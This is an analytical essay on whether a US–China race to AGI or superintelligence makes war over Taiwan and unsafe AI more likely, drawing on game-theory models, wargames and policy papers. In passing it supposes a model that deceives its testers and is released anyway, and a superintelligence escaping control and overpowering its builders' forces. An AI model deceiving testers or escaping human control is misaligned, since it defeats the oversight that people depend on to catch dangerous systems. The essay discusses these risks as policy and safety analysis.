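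Countries may also attack data centers in a war that the AI race did not cause. In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though it had not gone to war because of AI. Mueller expects that in a war over Taiwan, either the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry in the same way, to weaken its economy and armed forces or force it to make concessions. A strike on a data center during such a war would therefore be poor evidence that the AI race had caused the war.

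### The silicon shield

People have long argued that Taiwan's chip industry acts as a "silicon shield", because an invasion would disrupt factories that the whole world, including China, depends on. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that American export controls may be turning the industry into a target. Without free access to the best Taiwanese chips, China would lose less if production stopped, while American AI companies would lose a great deal. Beijing could therefore hope that a war would both achieve unification and let it catch up in AI.

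In 2025 China retaliated against technology controls by restricting vital exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick suggest that it could go further if its leaders came to think that the United States was pulling irrevocably ahead. The Cairo Review argued that if Beijing believed American companies were nearing AGI with Taiwanese chips, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise have considered.

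China still uses TSMC to some extent. Sherry Hsiao reported in her Council on Foreign Relations article that Chinese regulators were considering a rule to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made abroad, including by TSMC. Such a rule would reduce what China stood to lose in a war. But regardless of who could buy Nvidia's processors, an invasion would also put at risk China's foreign trade, much of its navy, and perhaps the Communist Party's hold on power.

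Hsiao instead took the proposed rule as evidence that Xi Jinping does not want Taiwan for its chip factories. If he did, it would make little sense for China to wean its AI industry off them. Beijing wanted the island long before large language models existed, and Xi has tied his legacy to getting it. In her view, the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance much more for Washington than for Beijing.

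This argument is persuasive about why China wants Taiwan, but it leaves open when and how China might act. A government can want a territory for reasons of history and pride and still weigh the consequences before trying to take it. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also say that politics will remain Beijing's main consideration, so they and Hsiao disagree less than it first appears. On either account, chips would matter mostly when Beijing's other reasons for and against acting were closely balanced.

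Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also think China has a reason to act sooner, because it will gain less by cutting off the chip supply from Taiwan once TSMC's plants in Arizona can meet enough American demand. The next two years are tense in any case, with a Communist Party congress due in late 2027 and presidential elections in both Taiwan and the United States in 2028.

But the move to Arizona also gives Beijing a reason to wait. If the United States no longer needed Taiwan's factories, it would have less reason to defend the island, and China might get what it wanted with much smaller losses by waiting. Which effect is larger depends on whether Chinese leaders care more about slowing American AI or about keeping the US Navy out of the war. If they think AGI is mostly hype, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick acknowledge they may, waiting looks better.

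Wargames give some support to the idea that chips could lead to an invasion. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes lessons from running Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. In about a third of the most recent games, compute was the leading factor in China's actions toward Taiwan, and Chinese forces invaded and seized TSMC's plants. This set American and other Western companies back significantly, and in some games it also helped China, if China got the plants running again.

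That striking share suggests that people who take the AI race seriously can quickly come to see Taiwan as a prize. It is not an estimate of what China would do. The players arrive thinking about compute because the game is about AI, and none of them has spent a career in the Communist Party or has to answer to the families of dead soldiers.

Some observers think even the ordinary fear of war is exaggerated. *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* (Liu, 2026) describes a building boom in Fujian, the Chinese province across the strait. The new projects include high-speed railways and an airport three kilometers from Kinmen, an island Taiwan controls. China also pays companies there to hire young people from Taiwan. Liu, who grew up in Fujian when people expected a war, takes this as a sign that the Chinese government is willing to wait. Taiwan was also far from the top of the agenda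 when Trump and Xi met in Washington in September.

Liu concedes that a building boom does not rule out war. The boom is decent evidence against a plan to invade in 2027, but weaker evidence against an unplanned war that began because an American breakthrough or a confrontation at sea had alarmed Chinese leaders.

### What Taiwan is worth to Washington

The AI race gives the United States more reason to care who controls Taiwan. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system relies on 150 supply partners there, according to Hsiao, and OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first chip, Jalapeño. If American leaders believe that AGI will decide the balance of power, they may think that losing these suppliers would mean losing the race.

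If Beijing becomes more confident that American forces would fight, war could become less likely, because an invasion would look more dangerous and its gains less certain. For a deliberate, carefully planned attack, this deterrent effect is probably the larger one.

If deterrence failed, however, the war would be worse, because two nuclear powers would be fighting, whereas the United States might otherwise have tried to stay out. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid one with better forces. China has long cared intensely about Taiwan. If the United States comes to care as much, both sides may refuse to back down until the risk of nuclear war is very high.

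Greater dependence could also make the United States respond more forcefully to pressure short of war. Suppose China's coast guard began to inspect cargo ships and aircraft bound for Taiwan, and AI companies warned the White House that the delays would make them lose the race. The president might order the navy to escort the ships, although a few years earlier the same president might have only protested. Beijing would then have to let the escorts through or confront them.

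So far there is little sign that dependence on Taiwan's chips has hardened American policy. Liu points out that the Trump administration has held up a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan and treated it as something to bargain with. In 2025 it also reportedly declined to approve a high-profile stop in New York by Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, although Taipei denied that this was why he canceled his trip. So an administration that wants to lead in AI has been fairly willing to accommodate Beijing on Taiwan. Companies and officials are also responding to their dependence by trying to move production elsewhere, which would reduce the stakes over time.

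### Misjudgment, speed and the case for going faster

States can also fail to reach a settlement because they disagree about who would win. Each side knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other does not, and each has a reason to bluff. AI makes this disagreement harder to resolve. States can count missile silos by satellite, but as Sarah Kreps points out, most progress in AI is hidden in data, code and private computing clusters. China might impose a quarantine on Taiwan, believing that its AI-guided drones were as good as American ones. If Washington was equally sure that they were not, neither side would see a reason to back down.

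Mueller points out in *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that uncertainty may make pressure for a preventive attack especially strong, but may also discourage leaders from taking a great risk to remove a danger they cannot measure.

The speed of AI progress could make misjudgments harder to correct. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Miles Brundage compares the present race with the Cold War, when the superpowers had many years to work out ideas such as mutually assured destruction and set up channels for talking to each other. He argues that AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government that thought its rival would soon be able to neutralize its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike on incomplete information.

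Brundage also worries about a "flash war". In the flash crash of 2010, automated trading helped send stock prices plunging and back up within minutes. Automated defenses on both sides of the Taiwan Strait could likewise react to each other and do serious damage before any commander understood what was happening, and hotlines might be too slow to help.

Mueller, by contrast, considers the historical evidence strong that wars start because leaders choose them, not by accident. But in those wars people decided when to open fire, so the history offers limited reassurance about weapons that fire without a human decision. Even so, turning a few minutes of automated shooting into an invasion would take a series of human decisions, and leaders who did not want a war could still call off the fighting. A flash war over Taiwan is most plausible if the two governments are already close to fighting and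 have authorized their weapons to fire automatically. Racing to AGI would not by itself force them to do that, but it would make officials more reluctant to let the other side's weapons react faster than their own.

Kreps draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Brundage about speed. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when everyone knows that something important is coming but nobody can tell how close a rival is. In the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were also deeply uncertain about each other as they went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If AGI came sooner, and governments could see it coming, the period of danger would be shorter.

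Kreps also thinks that AGI, once it arrived, could help governments understand one another. Officials could use it to model how a blockade would affect an economy, or how a rival would interpret a military exercise. If both sides' models gave similar forecasts, the two governments would be less likely to enter a conflict by accident. She has in mind each government using its own system, with common standards for testing the systems and presenting their results.

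Her argument about timing depends on both how much racing shortens the murky period and how much it raises the yearly risk of war. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of war is 2% in each year of the period. Over ten years, the total risk is about 18%. If racing cut the period to five years and left the yearly risk at 2%, the total would fall to about 10%. But if racing also doubled the yearly risk to 4%, the total would still be about 18%.

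Kreps's argument therefore depends heavily on openness. She assumes that governments can observe a rival's test results, the size of its training runs and other signs of progress, and she wants them to treat AGI as shared infrastructure instead of a secret weapon. A country racing for a decisive military advantage would have good reasons to hide these things. Kreps acknowledges that a government could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up when its rival did not. Her argument supports fast development with a good deal of transparency, which is quite different from what most advocates of racing have in mind.

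The danger might also continue after AGI arrives. If Burdette and Demelash are right that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one, the months after the first AGI could be more dangerous than the years before it. Also, in 2025 Kreps expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. If it takes only two or three, the murky period will already be short, and governments will gain much less by shortening it.

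### The record of arms races and strikes on nuclear programs

Political scientists have tested some of these ideas on earlier rivalries. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) studied arms races between long-standing rivals since the early nineteenth century, and found that rivals in an arms race were more likely to have both military disputes and wars. Much of the earlier research had started from disputes that had already broken out, so it could not show whether arms races made disputes more likely. Gibler and his colleagues avoided this problem by identifying arms races separately from disputes.

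This is evidence against the idea that building up arms usually keeps the peace. But the common-cause problem applies here too. Countries that expect a war buy weapons, so the expectation could explain both the arms race and the war. The study also measured growth in armed forces, whereas most of the AI race consists of private companies building data centers and selling subscriptions. China may not react to this commercial activity as it would to new bombers. The finding is more relevant to a race in which governments take over AI projects and put them to military use.

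Attacks on nuclear programs are a closer parallel to an attack on an AGI project. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied cases from the Second World War to the end of the twentieth century in which states attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking when the two countries had fought before, when their foreign policy interests diverged, and when the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic.

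The United States and China fought each other in Korea, and their interests now diverge sharply. The finding about autocracy would apply to an American attack on a Chinese project but not to a Chinese attack on an American one, which fits Burdette and Demelash's conclusion about monopolies. There is a direct precedent from the early 1960s, when American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program before it could test a bomb. They decided against it, and China tested one in 1964.

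The nuclear cases also show that a strike does not always lead to a wider war. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. But its attack on Iran in June 2025, which included strikes on nuclear sites, started a 12-day war that the United States briefly joined.

None of these targets had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China and the United States both do, so each is probably much less willing to attack the other than the historical frequency would suggest. An attacker would also be less sure of having prevented anything by striking an AGI project than by striking a reactor. Intelligence agencies know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much compute AGI needs, and a copy of a model could survive the destruction of the building where it was trained. However, a country that concentrated its best researchers and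 chips at a single secure site would make a successful strike easier, as Katzke and Futerman point out.

### Deterrence under restraint

Showing that racing makes war more likely requires comparing the risk of war from racing with the risk from restraint. If the United States slowed down but China did not, China might be first to have AGI-guided missiles and sensors, which Fearon gives as an example of how AGI could help a country seize territory. China could use better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. In that case, American racing would have prevented the war.

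This is a good argument against slowing down alone by so much that China takes a clear military lead. It is a weaker argument against an agreement that both countries slow down. If neither expected a sudden shift in power, the commitment problem would not give either a motive for a preventive attack. But each would need a way to check that the other was complying, because suspected cheating could revive that motive.

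An American lead in AI could also be slow to deter anyone. Fearon expects long delays before new models become weapons that troops can use. During that time, Chinese leaders might fear the lead while the forces they would have to fight were much the same as before, which would give them a reason to attack sooner.

The United States can also strengthen deterrence around Taiwan without AGI. Fearon argues that it could use existing technology to make its missile forces in the region much harder to destroy, by relying more on submarines, bombers and mobile launchers. That would make an invasion less attractive whether or not American companies were racing, without giving China new reason to fear that an American AGI was about to overturn the balance of power.

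## How racing could make AGI less safe

Even if racing to AGI didn't lead to war, it could push developers to use AGI before anyone knew how to control it. Rendall and colleagues assume that a careless AGI project is faster and easier than a careful one. They expect a race to leave less time for safety research, draw money and researchers away from it, make projects more secretive, and discourage Americans and Chinese from working on safety together.

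*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if racing makes AI advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. Companies that fear losing will also assign more of their staff and AI agents to making models more capable.

Racing could make existing safety research less useful too. Much of it consists of tests for dangerous behavior, and a test helps only if the developer can hold back a model that fails. Suppose a company discovers, a week before release, that its new model deceives the people testing it. If a rival is about to release something similar, managers may decide that they can't wait and release the model anyway.

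Secrecy also does harm, because a company that hides its methods from competitors hides them from outside scientists who might spot a flaw and from legislators who might want to regulate the company.

Some supporters of racing reply that safety research depends on having powerful models. Researchers can learn more about AGI from a system that is nearly AGI than from a weak one, and strong models can do some of the research themselves. Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense for this reason, and compares studying the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he believes that today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. So this is mainly an argument about when to slow down. It also applies only to technical problems. Dung and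 Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better models would not by themselves stop a government from misusing AGI or the loser of a race from starting a war.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of the problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

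A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The other important number, µ, sets how much the teams can differ in capability. When µ is small, a team can easily overtake a more capable one by skimping on safety.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. They all choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But in the cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs a greater risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

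s = µ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, they choose full safety. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Both would be twice as well off if they agreed on full safety, but each would then have a reason to cheat.

If teams know their own capability but not their rivals', weaker teams take more risk. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team. It chooses a safety level of s = lead / e, up to a maximum of 1, so it takes almost no precautions when it is barely ahead and is completely safe when its lead is at least e.

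The next table applies the formulas to four invented cases and gives the chance of disaster in each.

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

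Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Knowing everyone's capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing only their own, depending on µ and the level of enmity.

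The model's percentages are not forecasts. It also assumes that being safer means being slower, which is the claim critics of racing most need to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. For example, a company might win by being more careful if customers refused to buy AI agents that sometimes deleted their files. But customers can only punish failures they notice, and a model might behave well in ordinary use while having a flaw that mattered only once it was much more powerful.

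### What rivals know about each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. Two states compete, and the chance that one of them wins depends on its lead in performance and on m, which measures how decisive a lead is:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

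If m is 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning, however far ahead one of them is. A state with a lead of 0.5 has a 62% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 95% chance when m is 6. Races are usually more dangerous when m is high, because a little corner-cutting then greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

If states are open about their capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are nearly level and drastically cut safety. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness is safer than secrecy until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which m is infinite. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that the race becomes more dangerous if the loser's technology can cause a disaster too, because each state's caution then provides only part of the safety and each has less reason to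 be cautious.

They illustrate the effects of information with Cold War races. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961, when it learned of its mistake, the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviets had four. Better information would probably have slowed the Americans down. In 1957, however, information sped them up. The launch of Sputnik showed Washington that the Soviets were further along than it had thought, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite program that had suffered repeated delays. These examples are good evidence that information changes how fast governments go, but much weaker evidence that it changes how much risk they accept.

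The atomic bomb is a better example of a race with a safety problem. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States greatly increased its spending. In 1945 it went ahead with the first test although some physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Their calculations had shown that this was very unlikely.

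Emery-Xu and colleagues treat confidence in rapid progress as a sign that governments believe a race is decisive. American AI companies are very confident in rapid progress, which is a problem for Sarah Kreps's argument that openness would make the AI race more stable. If the United States and China learned that they were two months apart, both might do less safety testing. It might be safer for each side to let inspectors confirm that it had done its safety tests, without revealing how close it was to AGI.

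### When a shared catastrophe deters nobody

Governments might be expected to become more careful as the possible disaster gets worse. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this fails when the disaster would hit both sides equally. Two players are each able to launch an AGI. The prize is worth V, launching costs I, and the AGI is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both players suffer harm D. The player who launches second gets a share, S, of the prize. The value of launching first is

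(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the value of letting the rival launch is

SπV − (1 − π)D

A player launches if the first is greater than the second. Both contain the same expected harm, (1 − π)D, so it disappears when the player subtracts one from the other:

(1 − 2S)πV − I

The player launches whenever this is positive, that is, when V is greater than I / [(1 − 2S)π]. This condition does not depend on how bad the disaster would be.

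Suppose, with invented numbers, that a winner-takes-all prize is worth 100, launching costs 10, and the AGI is 80% likely to be safe, but an unsafe one would do 500 worth of damage to each player. Launching first is worth 80 − 100 − 10, or −30, while letting the rival launch is worth −100. So the player launches despite expecting a loss. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region". If the disaster were ten times worse, launching would be worth −930 and letting the rival launch −1,000, so launching would still be better by 70. A worse disaster only widens the range of prizes for which players launch at an expected loss.

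If neither player launched, both would get zero, which is much better than −30, but the model's assumption that a rival will launch if the player waits rules this out. If waiting had some chance of preventing the disaster, the size of the disaster would matter again. For example, with a 10% chance that the rival would never launch, the larger disaster makes waiting worth −900 and launching −930, so the player waits. With the smaller disaster, waiting is worth −90 and launching −30, so the player still launches.

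The cancellation also depends on the risk being the same whoever launches. If the rival would use the extra time for more testing, waiting would reduce the risk, and the reason to wait would grow with the size of the disaster. But if a player thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's, a worse disaster gives it more reason to launch. Tan calls this added benefit of launching first the "saviour premium", which equals D times the difference between the two chances of safety. In the original example, a government that put its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 70% would see an additional benefit of 50 from going first. Washington and Beijing could easily both believe that their own AGI would be safer.

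Finally, the winner must get almost all of the prize. If the two players shared it equally, neither would gain by going first. James Fearon doubts that AGI could cancel a nuclear deterrent. If he is right, a country could lose the race and keep its independence, so it would have much less to fear from waiting.

Other models give a different answer. In a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, mutual restraint can be stable if the danger from unsafe AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because the RAND model's players decide before the race begins, whereas Tan's players already expect each other to go ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race forever if the risk of disaster is low and don't race at all if it is high. Tan's result is most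 convincing for the last days of a race, when a player is almost sure its rival is about to launch. It is less convincing earlier, when each government can still influence what the other will do.

### Evidence from companies and governments

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. Pairs of volunteers chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. But each unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90%.

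The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. In further analysis that they had not planned in advance, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, although this difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

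This fits the worry about racing, but every volunteer had a competitor, so the experiment could not show how people would have behaved without one. It is also a poor test of Tan's model, in which an unsafe launch harms everyone, because the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to less careful competitors, and that there is little evidence on whether voluntary safety measures work in the long run. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that competition is driving a race to the bottom, and cites a May 2025 CNBC report in which experts said that Silicon Valley was putting products ahead of safety. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superhuman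 AI, after reportedly failing to give it the computing power it had promised.

In these cases, companies gave safety less priority than they had said they would, or than outsiders thought wise. Competition may not have been the reason, since a company with no rivals might also prefer selling a product to studying its flaws. The most direct testimony about the effect of competition comes from the companies' own leaders. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", though he thinks a "race to the top" can counteract it. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he finds those companies become much more interested in the practice.

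Companies have also recently shown more restraint than one would expect from the models. In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments on slowing AI, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). In November, Anthropic went further and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

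The delay is good evidence that rivalry does not always stop a company from slowing down, although six weeks is short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed Amodei's essay announcing the delay but thought it did not go far enough and that AI research should pause as soon as possible. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought the companies' competing incentives could make a real slowdown unlikely.

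Most of this evidence concerns competition between companies, which would continue even if the United States stopped racing China. To show that a national race makes AGI less safe, critics need evidence that it adds to the competitive pressure. The clearest sign is that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. A government can make every company in the country follow the same safety rules, so that none gains by ignoring them, but nobody can impose such rules on both the United States and China. A government that refuses to regulate for fear of China therefore also gives up the best remedy for commercial competition.

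Other government decisions fit the theory less well. Rendall and colleagues report that in early 2025 the federal government dismissed most of its employees working on AI, including AI safety. But the dismissals were part of a wider purge of recently hired staff, so rivalry with China does not explain them. The administration has also let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China. In September 2026 it took steps toward a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents, and a White House accord has since encouraged companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. So far the United States has raced inconsistently, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence at all.

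A national race could even reduce some of the pressure on safety. If Washington merged the leading American companies into one project, there would be fewer teams, although they would probably be more hostile to each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with no information and µ = 1, five companies with an enmity of 0.5 have a 60% chance of disaster, while two national projects with an enmity of 1 have a 50% chance. The pressure during a war might be worse than in either race.

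### When a lead buys time

Leopold Aschenbrenner replies to these worries that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it for extra safety work. The models partly support this. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with open information, the leader chooses full safety once its lead is large enough. A country that won the race by a wide margin might therefore be safer than one that agreed to go slowly but did not trust its rival to do so.

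For this to work, the lead has to be long enough, but the United States leads China by only months. It probably doesn't have even Amodei's year or two of extra time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long".

Racing also leaves less time for safety research. Suppose that without a race, researchers would have 24 months before AGI arrived. If racing doubles the speed of progress, they have 12. A country that spends all of a six-month lead on safety raises the total to only 18, and it would need a 12-month lead to make up the lost time. Aschenbrenner could answer that six months with nearly finished AGI are more useful to researchers than 12 months with weaker models. That may be true of technical research, but researchers would get those six months only if developers paused when pausing was hardest.

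A leader must also know that it is ahead before it can use its lead to work on safety. The United States was still rushing to catch up with the Soviet Union in missiles when it learned, in 1961, that it was well ahead. Tan expects that reliable monitoring would let a leader ignore its rival and concentrate on safety while the rival was far from being able to launch AGI. Near the end of the race, however, monitoring could make AGI less safe, because a country that saw it was about to lose might launch whatever system it had.

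*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), reaches a similar conclusion about countries that are behind. It compares them to runners. Those far behind give up, and those level with the leader may not dare to cheat, but those a little behind know they can win only by cutting corners. In the paper's model, this happens when enmity is high and the country behind is fairly capable, which reasonably describes China in 2026. An American lead could then make American AGI safer and Chinese AGI more dangerous.

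Theft could erase the lead before anyone had used it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which only the highest level protects a company from the best-resourced state hackers. In 2025 observers generally placed AI companies at level two or three. A rival could also copy some of a model's abilities by training its own system on the model's answers. But a thief would still need enough chips to run and improve the stolen model, so the United States would keep its advantage in compute.

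Even a long, secure lead makes AGI safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumes an American government that cares about safety, while the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would follow human intentions. Progress on safety can also increase the total risk. Stafford and colleagues find that this can happen when a very dangerous technology becomes somewhat safer, because states that would have left it alone decide to use it.

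A company that uses the American lead over China to slow down for safety also risks falling behind other American companies. Anthropic could delay a model by three months and stay ahead of every Chinese developer, yet fall behind OpenAI and Google. The delay would then make the country little safer, because another American company would build the more powerful model. Amodei's plan for companies in democracies to agree on common limits would address this, but he acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government help.

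## When the reason for racing also raises both dangers

Racing to superintelligence is worth great risks only if the winner gains something enormous, which most advocates expect to be a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring such an advantage should, for the same reason, expect the race to be unusually dangerous. They address people who already hold that expectation and do not try to show that it is right.

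### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman start by assuming, as advocates of racing do, that the first state with ASI could defeat any rival without it, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.

They write about ASI rather than AGI because the military claim is clearest for ASI. A country might gain more from spreading AGI through its economy than from inventing it first, and its rivals could do the same. ASI would be decisive only if it brought a very rapid leap in military power and let its owner escape nuclear retaliation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects claims of this kind. In one, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and two technology executives compare the only country with superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

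If Chinese leaders expected the same thing, they would see an American ASI project as a threat to their survival and would have to stop it before the Americans finished. A full nuclear exchange would be as bad as the outcome they feared, but they might hope that an attack with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons would stay limited. Patell and Guest likewise think that a threatened government could accept some risk of nuclear war to keep its independence. American writers have given Beijing reason to worry. In 2024 Amodei wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

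Katzke and Futerman think the United States could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions:

- Its nuclear-armed rivals have not realized what ASI could do. But then they are not racing either, and the United States has no need to hurry.
- It can hide how close it is. This would be hard, because a project that large would show up in electricity use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
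- China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning to leave the Americans alone. The race would then be very close, and neither side would have the spare time that Aschenbrenner wants to spend on safety.

They take no position on how likely people are to lose control of ASI, but argue that the danger is greater if ASI is decisive. The harm would be greater because a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. A loss of control would also be more likely. To be decisive, an ASI would need an edge over every other advanced AI system at the time, as well as over armies. A country is most likely to get that far ahead if AI improves extremely fast, perhaps because AI systems are doing the research. Methods that controlled one model might then fail on a far more capable successor, and engineers would have very little time to find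 new ones.

Aschenbrenner thought a lead of only months could be decisive if there was a rapid intelligence explosion, because those months might separate roughly human-level AI from far superhuman AI. The American lead over China is a matter of months, so people who think it could prove decisive are almost bound to expect the kind of progress that leaves engineers the least time to make AI safe.

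Katzke and Futerman add a third danger, that a controlled ASI could end democracy in the country that built it. The company, project leader or security officials in charge would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans as over China, and a race would give them a reason to work quickly and in secret.

### The triple risk

Nearly two years later, Rendall and colleagues came up with a similar list of three dangers: losing the race, starting a war and losing control of superintelligence. They mention the danger of an American dictator only in passing.

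They disagree with Katzke and Futerman mainly about preventive war, because they expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from "engaging in ostensibly harmless activity". Most of the routes to war they describe do not require anyone to believe in superintelligence. For instance, automated weapons could leave leaders less time to decide, and a government might not know that secret cyberattacks had already compromised its forces.

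This strengthens their warning about war, because the warning holds even if leaders never take ASI seriously. But it also weakens the link between the two dangers, because fast, unreliable military AI could escalate a crisis over Taiwan even if superintelligence were decades away.

Rendall and colleagues cite Katzke and Futerman, so the overlap between the lists is not independent confirmation. Both papers also rest largely on reasoning about a technology that nobody has built.

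### One hypothesis behind several estimates

The Manhattan Trap describes an unusual common cause of both dangers, the possibility that ASI would be decisive. Unlike bad relations between Washington and Beijing, which people can observe, this is an open question about the future. The answer affects how much the winner would gain as well as the risks of war and unsafe AI, so a government that estimates the three separately can get a badly misleading result.

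Suppose, with invented numbers, that ASI has a 30% chance of being decisive. If it is decisive, winning is worth 100 units to the United States, but the country has only a 30% chance of a clean win, in which it gets ASI first without a war or a loss of control. If ASI is not decisive, winning is worth 10 units, but the chance of a clean win is 80%.

| | Chance | Prize | Chance of a clean win | Contribution to expected value |
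|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI is decisive | 30% | 100 | 30% | 9 |
| ASI is not decisive | 70% | 10 | 80% | 5.6 |
| Overall | 100% | 37 on average | 65% on average | 14.6 |

If one office reports the average prize and another reports the average chance of a clean win, an official who multiplies the two gets about 24. The true expected value is 14.6. The official's estimate is too high because the largest prize comes only with poor odds.

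The mistake grows if failure does harm. Suppose a failed race does 50 units of harm if ASI is decisive and 10 if it is not. Racing is then worth 30 − 35, or −5, in the decisive case and 8 − 2, or 6, in the other, for an average of 2.7. An official who used separate averages would get about 16. With these figures, the more confident people are that ASI would be decisive, the less they should want to race. But if failure in the decisive case did only 30 units of harm, racing would be worth 9 there, and greater confidence that ASI would be decisive would again be a reason to race.

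Advocates of racing can fairly object that these sums leave out the harm that could come from holding back. A Chinese monopoly on ASI would be far worse for Americans if ASI is decisive, so racing might then be the better choice even at −5. Katzke and Futerman reply that China faces much the same dangers, so both countries would prefer to hold back if each could trust the other to do so.

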